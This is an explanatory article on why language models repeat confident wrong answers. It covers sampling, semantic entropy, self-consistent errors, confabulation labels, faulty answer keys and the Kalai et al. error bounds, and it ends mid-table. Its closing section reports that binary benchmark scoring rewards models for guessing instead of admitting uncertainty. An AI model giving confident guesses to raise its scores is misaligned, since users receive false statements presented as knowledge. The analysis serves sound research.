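# Systematic and persistent errors in large language models: whether they can be eliminated or only reduced

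## How a language model answers, and when an error is systematic

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They get a great deal right but also give some wrong answers. Many of these change when the user asks again. Others recur on every attempt, in the same confident tone, and some of those persist even after a user points out the mistake or the developer retrains the model.

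A *systematic error* is a wrong answer that a model repeats, in substance, each time someone asks it the same question. A *persistent error* is a systematic error that survives an attempt to remove it, such as a correction, retraining or a new model version. Many papers call all such errors "hallucinations", a word that other researchers dispute. Whether developers can eliminate these errors or only make them rarer depends partly on how a model arrives at an answer and partly on what "eliminate" means.

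### From text to answer

A model does not hold a list of questions and answers. It consists of a very large set of numbers, the weights, which fix how strongly each unit in a network of simple calculating units acts on the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers arrive at those numbers in stages. In pretraining they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make its predictions better. For text, the thing to predict is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. The model's probability for a whole text is the probability of each token given everything before it, all multiplied together. For a text of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$, that is

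$$P(abc) = P(a) \times P(b \text{ after } a) \times P(c \text{ after } ab)$$

Pretraining data consist only of examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out.

Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on chosen examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check in subjects like mathematics and programming. Both steps change the model's weights, which ordinary use leaves unchanged. A correction typed into a chat only adds text to the input.

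Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The program draws one at random in those proportions, appends it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors likely tokens. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At $T = 1$, the probabilities stay the same. At $T = 0.5$, the three candidates move to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at $T = 0$ the program always takes the most likely token. At temperatures above zero, one unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the answer, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

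Commercial services give varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to server load. The number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and the order can slightly change the sum because computers keep a limited number of digits. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

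### Ten runs of the same question

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told the model to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

The table extends that case to ten runs and compares it with a question that gets the same wrong answer every time. Only the first three dates are real outputs, and the other entries are illustrative.

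| Question | Ten answers | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| When is this researcher's birthday? | 3 July, 15 June, 1 January, 22 February, 9 April, 30 August, 17 March, 11 May, 26 January, 8 July | Varies |
| Is there a seahorse emoji? | "Yes", ten times | Systematic |
| Is there a seahorse emoji? (after a correction) | "Yes", ten times | Systematic and persistent |

There has never been a seahorse emoji. The table simplifies the real episode: according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, ChatGPT gave a long reply that switched between yes and no, while Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly. If all ten answers in the last row had been "no", the correction would have worked, at least for this wording. If six had been "no" and four "yes", it would have turned a systematic error into one that varies, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

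Some real cases also do not fit a single row. Kalai's group asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials the model answered "2" or "3". Under the strict definition this error is not systematic, because the wrong answer varied, even though asking again never produced the correct one.

At temperature 0, almost every answer repeats, so repetition at that setting is very weak evidence that an error is systematic. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, therefore took the temperature-0 answer, drew fifteen more at temperature 0.5, and counted a wrong answer as a "self-consistent error" only if all sixteen meant the same thing. Small samples can also mislead, because a model that gave the right answer one time in twenty would still produce ten wrong answers in a row about 60% of the time.

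### Reading a model's confidence

The simplest measure of confidence is token probability, which is how likely the model rated the tokens it produced. This can understate the model's confidence in an answer that has many wordings. The probability is split among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", so each wording can have a low probability even when all the model's answers name the same city.

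Another approach is to ask several times and look at agreement. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed, is a careful version of this. Their program samples ten answers and groups those that mean the same, treating two answers as equivalent if each one implies the other. It then adds up the probability $p_c$ of each group $c$ and computes

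$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If each answer counts equally, the ten birthdays form ten groups and $H = \ln 10 \approx 2.3$. The ten answers of "yes" form one group, so $H = 0$. The program can group answers wrongly. In one of the paper's examples, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, so a harmless difference in precision counted as uncertainty.

A tester can also measure confidence by asking the model. The tester can ask for a percentage, or show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read off the probability of the token "True", a method known as P(True). According to earlier work reviewed in *I-CALM* (2026), token probabilities and stated confidence agree only partly. Training on human feedback can also make a model's language more confident than its accuracy justifies.

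A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 500 questions it answers with 90% confidence, it should get about 450 right, and of 500 it answers with 60% confidence, about 300. If it gets only 350 of the first group right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

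A model can be calibrated without being accurate. One that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error, as the same group notes in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Calibration also describes a batch of answers rather than any single one. The calibrated model above still gives 50 wrong answers at 90% confidence, and its calibration does not show which answers are wrong or whether the same errors will recur.

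Researchers use a different metric, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), to judge how well an uncertainty measure picks out individual wrong answers. The AUROC is the chance that the measure scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the measure separates right and wrong answers perfectly. In tests by Farquhar's group, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

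Those averages mix errors that vary with errors that repeat. Tan and colleagues separated them. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on a set of science questions were:

| Measure | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. If all the samples agree, the entropy is near zero. Some correct answers vary more than that, so repeated errors look safer than those correct answers. The fall in the other two measures is more informative, because their definitions don't require it. Farquhar warned of this gap when he presented his method, telling the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

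### Why repetition matters

A bathroom scale that wobbles by a kilo either way is easy to live with: weigh yourself ten times and take the average. A scale that always reads two kilos too high gives an average that is two kilos too high. In statistics the expected squared error of an average of $m$ independent readings is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the random scatter and $b$ is the constant offset, or bias. More readings shrink the second term and do nothing to the first.

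For language models, the usual counterpart of averaging is self-consistency, which means sampling many answers and keeping the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a case in which forty samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. The method can work even when the model is wrong most of the time. If 30% of its answers are right and the other 70% are scattered over many different wrong answers, the right answer is still the most common.

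But suppose the other 70% of runs all give the same wrong answer. A single run is then right 30% of the time, but a majority vote of nine runs is right only about 10% of the time, and adding more runs lowers that even more. So the book's further statement that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples holds only where the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the same wrong answer on every run, voting doesn't change the result.

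Weighting the votes by confidence does not solve the problem either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) covers seven weighting schemes on eight models and five benchmarks, and weighting did not significantly beat a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations. The paper also reports that models that write out intermediate steps before answering make fewer errors, but their errors cluster more on the same wrong answer.

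Asking a model the same question twice gives a rough idea of what share of its errors repeat. In their 2026 paper, Kalai's group asked four leading models of the time 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The shares of wrong answers, calculated from the paper's scores, fell as follows.

| Model | Wrong answers, asked once | Wrong answers, after the agreement check |
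|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

About two thirds of the errors disappeared for three of the models and one third for Claude. Some correct answers disappeared too (Grok 4 dropped from 49% correct to 36%). Some of the remaining errors are not systematic, since two matching answers are weak evidence that a third would match, and a model can misjudge whether its answers agree. Still, a good part of the remaining errors would presumably persist even if the models were asked more times.

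### Three meanings of "eliminate"

People who argue about whether these errors can be eliminated often have different goals in mind.

The most demanding goal is for a model to make no errors on any input. A model that always replies "I don't know" meets it trivially, because it never says anything false, so the goal is interesting only for a model that must also give useful answers. OpenAI's position is that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Abstaining seems to help less with systematic errors, because it requires some sign of uncertainty, and samples that agree on the same wrong answer don't provide one.

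A more modest goal is to eliminate errors within a bounded domain. Kalai and his co-authors describe a system that does this by using a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums like 3 + 8, and by replying "I don't know" to everything else. The hard part is how far anyone can widen the domain while keeping the guarantee.

The third goal is to remove a particular known error, such as the miscounted Ds. DeepSeek-R1, a step-by-step reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably counts one D. Switching to R1 avoids the error but leaves DeepSeek-V3 no better at counting. A developer could remove many known errors this way without learning much about the ones nobody has found yet.

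## How repeated, confident errors are identified and counted

To find systematic errors that nobody has listed in advance, a tester asks a model many questions with known answers, several times each, and looks for wrong answers that recur. The count depends heavily on factors such as the temperature, the wording of the questions and the quality of the answer key.

### Sixteen answers to one question

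In Tan and colleagues' sixteen-answer test, another model first compares the temperature-0 answer with the reference answer and discards refusals. If the temperature-0 answer is wrong, the error is self-consistent when all fifteen samples at temperature 0.5 agree with it and inconsistent when any of them differs.

This rule is strict. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 95% of the time, fifteen further samples all match it only 46% of the time ($0.95^{15}$), so more than half of such errors are classed as "inconsistent". The low temperature has the opposite effect because it makes matches more likely. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to a one-token wrong answer and 20% to the correct one. At temperature 1, the chance of fifteen matches is about 4%. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 94%, and the chance of fifteen matches rises to 40%. A count of self-consistent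 errors therefore means little without the number of samples and the temperature.

The researchers ran this count on nine open models from 2024, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, using science and trivia questions. Inconsistent errors fell steeply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The larger models made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their errors were self-consistent.

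Tan and colleagues take this to mean that self-consistent errors resist scaling. But larger models may just give more consistent answers overall, whether right or wrong. Some errors that varied in smaller models would then pass the sixteen-match test and replace, in the count, errors that the larger models had eliminated. The totals would look the same under either explanation, so telling them apart would require following individual questions from the small models to the large ones.

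Semantic entropy failed on repeated errors across four models and two question sets. Its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54 on these self-consistent errors, around or below chance, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones.

A probe did better. This is a small neural network that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones from the model's hidden states, the numbers its units produce while it processes text. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, a probe reached 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones. So the hidden states contain some trace of a repeated error even when the model's answers show no sign of it.

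The researchers then added a second model. They fed it the question and the first model's answer, trained another probe on its hidden states, and mixed the two error scores:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second}}$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, by trying values on held-out data. In the example above, the mixture raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. When the probes were trained on trivia and tested on science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83. Across all models and question sets, the gain was between 0.01 and 0.10.

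Much of this gain seems to come from using a bigger model. For answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on the model itself scored 0.825. A probe on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 in the mixture, so the smaller model's own states added almost nothing. A Llama model with only 3 billion weights still raised the score to 0.845, which suggests that even a weaker second model helps. This matters for the strongest models because their developers may have no larger model to check them with.

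### Asking in other words

All sixteen answers in that test come from a single wording of the question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) take a question that a model answered wrongly and reword it without adding hints. They also vary the instruction that comes with it (for instance, "Output only the answer") and decoding settings such as temperature. Their full grid has 30 rewordings, three instructions and five decoding settings, or 450 combinations per question.

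Let $c_0$ be the original prompt, $V$ the set of other conditions and $r(c)$ the model's answer under condition $c$. Every answer is either correct, an expression of uncertainty or a committed wrong answer. If $r(c_0)$ is correct, there is no error to classify. Otherwise the question gets exactly one of three labels, where $c$ ranges over $c_0$ and everything in $V$:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
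| Semantic illusion | $r(c)$ is correct for at least one $c$ |
| Expressed uncertainty | $r(c)$ is correct for no $c$, and expresses uncertainty for at least one |
| Confabulation | $r(c)$ is a committed wrong answer for every $c$ |

This scheme reserves the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so only semantic illusions and confabulations count. Only 35% of the 91 papers in the group's audit restrict the word this way. When labels are assigned, one correct answer takes precedence over any number of wrong ones. If there is no correct answer, one "I don't know" takes precedence over hundreds of confident errors.

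The two tests can give different results. In an invented example, someone asks a model who designed the Calder Street Library, and the right answer is Ruth Ellery.

| Wording | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who designed the Calder Street Library? | Edwin Marsh, 16 times out of 16 |
| Which architect designed the library on Calder Street? | Edwin Marsh |
| The Calder Street Library is the work of which architect? | Ruth Ellery |
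| Eight more rewordings | Edwin Marsh seven times, Ruth Ellery once |

This is a self-consistent error under the sixteen-answer test, with a semantic entropy of zero. It is a semantic illusion under the rewording test, because two of the ten rewordings produced the right name. If all ten had produced "Edwin Marsh", it would be a confabulation. If nine had produced "Edwin Marsh" and one had produced "I'm not sure", it would count as expressed uncertainty.

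Two correct answers out of ten is a realistic figure. Among the semantic illusions in the experiments, the median share of rewordings that produced the correct answer was 17% for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. Someone who rewords a question once will therefore usually get another wrong answer. A user who doesn't already know the answer also can't tell which name is right, and taking the most common answer across the ten rewordings would give the wrong one, Edwin Marsh, by eight to two.

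An error can also be a confabulation without being self-consistent, as when a model gives a different wrong birthday on each attempt and never gives the right date under any condition. Tan and colleagues check whether the wrong answer stays the same, while Kim and colleagues check whether the right answer ever appears. The most persistent errors would meet both criteria, with the model giving the same wrong answer under every wording, but neither group counts these separately.

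### What a confabulation count means

The labels are fairly stable. Labels based on only about ten of the 30 rewordings matched those from the full set with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Under one of the more random decoding settings, Llama's answers were word-for-word identical only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. The researchers recommend about ten rewordings at or near temperature 0, which takes little enough computation for routine use.

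The instructions had a much larger effect than the decoding settings. The group labeled all errors twice, the second time instructing the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

| Label | Answer-only instructions | With the "I don't know" instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

The extra instruction turned nearly all the confabulations into admissions of uncertainty. But the share of errors for which no condition produced the right answer fell only from 38% to 36%.

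Kim and colleagues call the confabulation count an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, meaning facts that no prompt can bring out of the model. Further rewordings can lower the count but not raise it, because later wrong answers don't undo a correct one. In the experiments, the share of confabulations reclassified as semantic illusions leveled off between 18% and 24% as rewordings accumulated. The model might still answer some of the rest correctly under an untested wording.

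The model may lack access to more than the 4% of answers shown in the table, because the 32% under expressed uncertainty also have no correct answer on record.

Lucky guesses can also distort the count. Suppose a model doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses a random date under each condition. It would be right at least once about 3% of the time with ten conditions, but about 71% of the time with 450, and the question would then count as a semantic illusion. The researchers checked that their rewordings made the correct answer no more likely on average, which is evidence against hidden hints but not against lucky guesses. The number of questions missed under every condition is an upper bound on the number that no prompt gets right. As an estimate of how many facts the model never learned, it could be too low or too high.

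### Fourteen methods, sorted by type of error

With the labels in hand, the group re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The questions asked for short facts, and the methods saw only the original wording, never the rewordings or the labels. Seven of the methods rely on some estimate of uncertainty. Their average results were:

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
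|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, answer-only labels | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Missed, labels with "I don't know" | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Corrected once detected, answer-only labels | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Corrected once detected, labels with "I don't know" | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

The two kinds of error differ most clearly in how often they were corrected. These methods fixed about three in ten of the semantic illusions they flagged, but almost none of the confabulations. The detection results are less firm. Miss rates differed between methods by 20 to 30 percentage points, so the gap between 34% and 36% is too small to be meaningful. The 50% figure covers only errors that the model asserted even when it was allowed to say "I don't know". These errors probably matter most to users, but they are only 4% of the total.

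The detectors also gave their highest suspicion scores to answers that expressed uncertainty (0.61 on average, against 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions, with answer-only labels). Readers hardly need a detector for answers that include "I'm not sure", yet a method can get a good overall score largely by flagging such answers.

Of the 14 methods, only those that bring in outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%. Even these did better on semantic illusions, perhaps because the added material often lacked the specific fact the model was missing. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read hidden states were best at detecting confabulations, and those that look for hedging in the model's wording were worst. This fits the probes' advantage in the sixteen-answer test.

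One could object that the result is circular, because a confabulation is by definition an error that rewording doesn't fix, so prompt-level methods would be expected to fail on it. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the rewordings, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use rewording. Their reply addresses any leak from the labels into the test, but not the effect of selection. Questions that a model never gets right are presumably harder than those it sometimes gets right, and almost any remedy would do worse on them. The labels are still useful to developers, since testing ten rewordings costs less than building a retrieval system for an error that didn't need one.

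### Repetition in newer models

Both tests used fairly small open models from 2024 and 2025. Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this changes how errors repeat. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* isolates the effect with Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode a user can turn on or off without changing the weights. Instead of an all-or-nothing rule, the paper uses a collision index. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, then

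$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

is the chance that two of the wrong answers, picked at random, are the same. With six wrong answers of which four are identical and the others all differ, $C = (4 \times 3)/(6 \times 5) = 0.4$.

Turning reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the index rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Accuracy also improved. The share of problems that the models got right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. These figures don't show whether the number of repeated errors went up or down.

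The evidence for commercial models is less complete. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes runs by 53 participants in a graduate course, who asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions multiple-choice science questions 50 times each at temperature 1. GPT-4.1 chose the same option at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those its choice was wrong. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them. Participants wrote their own prompts, so these errors persisted across at least some changes of wording.

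Multiple-choice questions exaggerate repetition, however, because a model can favor certain positions in the list. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across all the orderings for only 56% of them. A smaller check on Claude Opus 4.7, with ten answers to each of 48 questions, found at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions. The majority answer was wrong on 36% of those, or about 15 questions. The model's overall accuracy was only 58%, which is low for a leading model and makes the set-up a little suspect. The check is reasonable evidence that a 2026 model repeats errors, but it is a poor estimate of how often that happens.

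Consistent answers to related questions may not be a sign of reliability either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a medical case study in which models that applied concepts more consistently were also more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after adjusting for benchmark scores.

Results from the fall of 2026 look better. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes three runs of several leading models on 25 solvable problems. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 every time. GPT-6 Sol solved 16 every time, eight in some runs but not others, and one never, so most of its trouble on this set was variation between runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed six problems in all three runs, though it may not have made the same error each time. A set of 25 problems is also too small to reveal rare errors.

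### When the answer key is wrong

A model that can answer a question correctly tends to give that answer every time, so if the answer key is wrong, the test records a self-consistent error. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong and a model reliably gives the true answer to 18 of those 20 questions. If it also makes 60 genuine self-consistent errors, the test records 78, of which 18 (23%) are actually correct answers. A better model might reliably give the true answer to 19 of the 20 and make only five genuine self-consistent errors. The test would then record 24, of which 19 (79%) are actually correct answers.

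Wrong answer keys could partly explain why self-consistent errors stay level as models grow. When a key is wrong, a model that repeatedly gives the true answer is counted as making a self-consistent error. These miscounts set a minimum for the error count, and that minimum can rise with model size because larger models give the true answer more often. Tan and colleagues checked their grading by hand and found one disagreement in 300 samples, but that check appears to cover whether answers matched the reference, not whether the reference was right. Regrading with corrected keys would show how much of the trend comes from wrong keys.

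Answer keys written by experts have the same problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations collected from theoretical physicists. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several. When the organizers went back to the physicists, some of the physicists' own solutions turned out to contain subtle errors. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's. Its final score, with web search, was 49 out of 50. No agent solved the remaining problem, whose solution depends partly on a loose reading of the question.

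Each agent went through the problems once with web search and once without, so the study provides little evidence about repetition. In one suggestive case, Claude Opus 5.5 made the same false claim in both runs about how fast an infinite series converges. The correction process is also biased. If experts re-examine only the answers that disagree with the key, they will miss wrong answers that match a wrong key.

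*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a larger audit of repeated failures. Physicists reviewed questions from two physics benchmarks that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on all five attempts, and decided what had gone wrong.

| Benchmark | Failed every attempt | Faulty question or key | Correct answer, wrongly graded | Genuine model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
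| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |

Only 11 of the 154 apparent failures (7%) were actual model errors. In one of the grading errors, a program gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the answer key had the same value written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

The reviewers saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, which may have swayed them. When two people reviewed the same question, they often disagreed at first. But even if every case in which only one of the two reviewers blamed the model were an error, the total number of errors would be at most 30 of 154, or about a fifth.

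Genuine repeated errors remained after the questions were corrected. Ansari and colleagues re-ran GPT-5.6 Sol four times on 462 checked or repaired questions from six benchmarks. The paper's scores imply about 227 wrong answers, 104 of them on 26 questions that the model never got right. In several cases, all four attempts contained the same mistake. In two of these, the physics was right but the model did not do what the question asked. One question asked for the sum of three numbers that the model had to work out first. Each time, it correctly found 48, 16 and 128 but then added their reciprocals, giving 35/384 instead of 192. In the other, it used a wavelength that the question had explicitly excluded.

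## Errors from guessing: the statistics of training and the scoring of tests

DeepSeek-V3 was guessing when it gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues developed a general explanation for such errors. They prove that pretraining produces a model that states falsehoods at a predictable rate. They argue that post-training leaves much of the guessing in place because guessing raises scores on the tests that developers compete on.

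### From writing text to judging it

The proof compares writing a text with classifying one as valid or an error, a task the paper calls "Is-It-Valid". Any language model can act as a classifier because it assigns a probability to every text. It labels a text valid if that probability is above a cut-off, and an error otherwise. A model that classifies texts badly in this way must also write falsehoods, and the theorem quantifies how many.

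Take all the plausible texts of some kind and split them into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$, containing $|V|$ and $|E|$ texts. The classifier sits an exam. Half the items come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are random picks from $E$, each equally likely. The cut-off is $1/|E|$. Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

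where

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text the model writes is an error;
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the exam that the classifier gets wrong;
- $|V|/|E|$ is small whenever there are many ways to be wrong for each way to be right;
- $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration: the gap between how often the model writes texts above the cut-off and how often those same texts occur in the language it was trained on.

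The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting a false text. Each false text makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the exam, but the classifier accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model writes each accepted false text at least twice as often as it comes up on the exam. The second is rejecting a true text. If a share $q$ of the training language lies at or below the cut-off, the classifier gets $q/2$ of the exam wrong this way. The model writes texts at or below the cut-off with a total probability of at least $q - \delta$. At most $|V|/|E|$ of that can come from valid texts, since there are $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

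The bound is close to the actual error rate in a simple example. Suppose a model has never read a certain person's birthday, and the possible replies are 365 dates and "I don't know". Two replies are valid (the true date and "I don't know") and 364 are errors. With no information, the model spreads its probability evenly over the dates, so each gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364. No reply is above the cut-off, so $\delta = 0$ and the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half the exam, so the classifier's error rate is 0.5. The bound is therefore $2 \times 0.5 - 2/364$, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

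A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and the bound is consistent with this. If the training text always states a date, this model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs there, so $\delta = 1$ and the bound falls below zero. A pretrained model can therefore avoid these errors only by being badly calibrated.

Pretraining works against that. Suppose 60% of the training text lies above the cut-off, but the model gives it a total probability of only 50%. Raising the probabilities of all those texts by the same small factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would improve the model's predictions. $\delta$ equals the slope of the training loss under this adjustment. If the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, then once training has settled at a minimum, the slope is zero and so is $\delta$.

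The bound applies to any network design, whether or not the model predicts one word at a time. It assumes clean training text and prompts that resemble those in training. Kalai and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where either fails. The bound also treats every reply as right, wrong or an abstention, with no degrees of error. It is useful only when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. On a true-or-false question, $|V|/|E|$ is at least 1, so the bound sets no minimum error rate above zero. The paper has a separate version for multiple choice.

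### A corpus of birthdays

To get an error rate from the theorem, we need the classifier's misclassification rate. This is easy to work out for some facts, because no pattern connects the question to the answer. Kalai and colleagues compare them to guessing a pet's birthday from its photo, where even the best algorithm would fail. They model these "arbitrary facts" by assuming that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. If the answer is not in the training text, nothing the model has learned helps, and the classifier does no better than chance. Doubling a misclassification rate of one half gives an error rate of about 100% on facts the model has never seen.

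Alan Turing found a way to estimate, from the sample alone, how often a question will concern such a fact. Suppose a corpus has 100 million birthday statements, of which 20 million concern a person whose birthday appears only once. A statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being the only one about that person, in which case the remaining corpus doesn't contain the birthday. So about 20% of new statements from the same source should also concern people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus.

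On those questions a calibrated model states a date as often as the training text would, and is right one time in 365. Its error rate over all birthday questions is then about 20%. The theorem turns this into a guarantee. If $s$ is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once and $N$ is the number of statements, then with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s \;-\; \frac{2}{364} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

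For the corpus above, the floor is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18.0%, less any miscalibration. The paper also describes a calibrated model whose error rate here would be at most 20.1%, so the floor is close to what is achievable. With only a million statements, the sampling term grows to 11.8% and the guaranteed floor falls to 7.7%.

The model in the paper's upper bound memorizes every birthday it has seen, even once, and errs only on people missing from the corpus. The result therefore doesn't imply that models get once-seen facts wrong. Those facts matter because counting them shows how much is missing. The 20% is a share of statements, not people. If the other 80 million statements concern a million celebrities, the people mentioned once are 95% of everyone in the corpus.

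The idea goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved a similar lower bound on the error rate of a model that writes without a prompt and cannot abstain. The proof assumes, roughly, that no unseen claim is far more likely to be true than the average unseen claim. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about who ate what for lunch, and where, appear only once. If so, a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements of that kind. More data may not help much, because in many natural collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from their training text, which raises that share.

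Later work supports the link between once-seen facts and errors, at least on a small scale. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained models on corpora with a controlled share of once-seen facts, and errors rose roughly linearly with that share. They then deliberately worsened the calibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. In some cases this halved the error rate. This shows directly that a developer can reduce errors by worsening calibration, as the $\delta$ term predicts. *Innovation* (2026) separates two consequences of the 2023 result: a calibrated model must make some errors once the share of missing facts exceeds the correction terms, and its error rate will be close to that share. The proofs from computability theory that people cite to show hallucination is inevitable give no such rate.

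### Why a guess always pays

Post-training doesn't have to preserve calibration, so it could remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that test scoring hinders this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model assigns probability $p$ to its answer being right, its expected score is $p$ for answering and zero for abstaining, so answering is better for every $p$ above zero. On a thousand birthdays that were not in its training data, a model that guesses will score about three points, compared with zero for one that abstains.

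The paper reviews ten popular benchmarks. Nine of them grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric under which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing errors.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold $t$ and make a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points, with one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining. The expected score for answering is then

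$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The break-even point is the threshold itself.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score, 60% sure | Expected score, 80% sure | Expected score, 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
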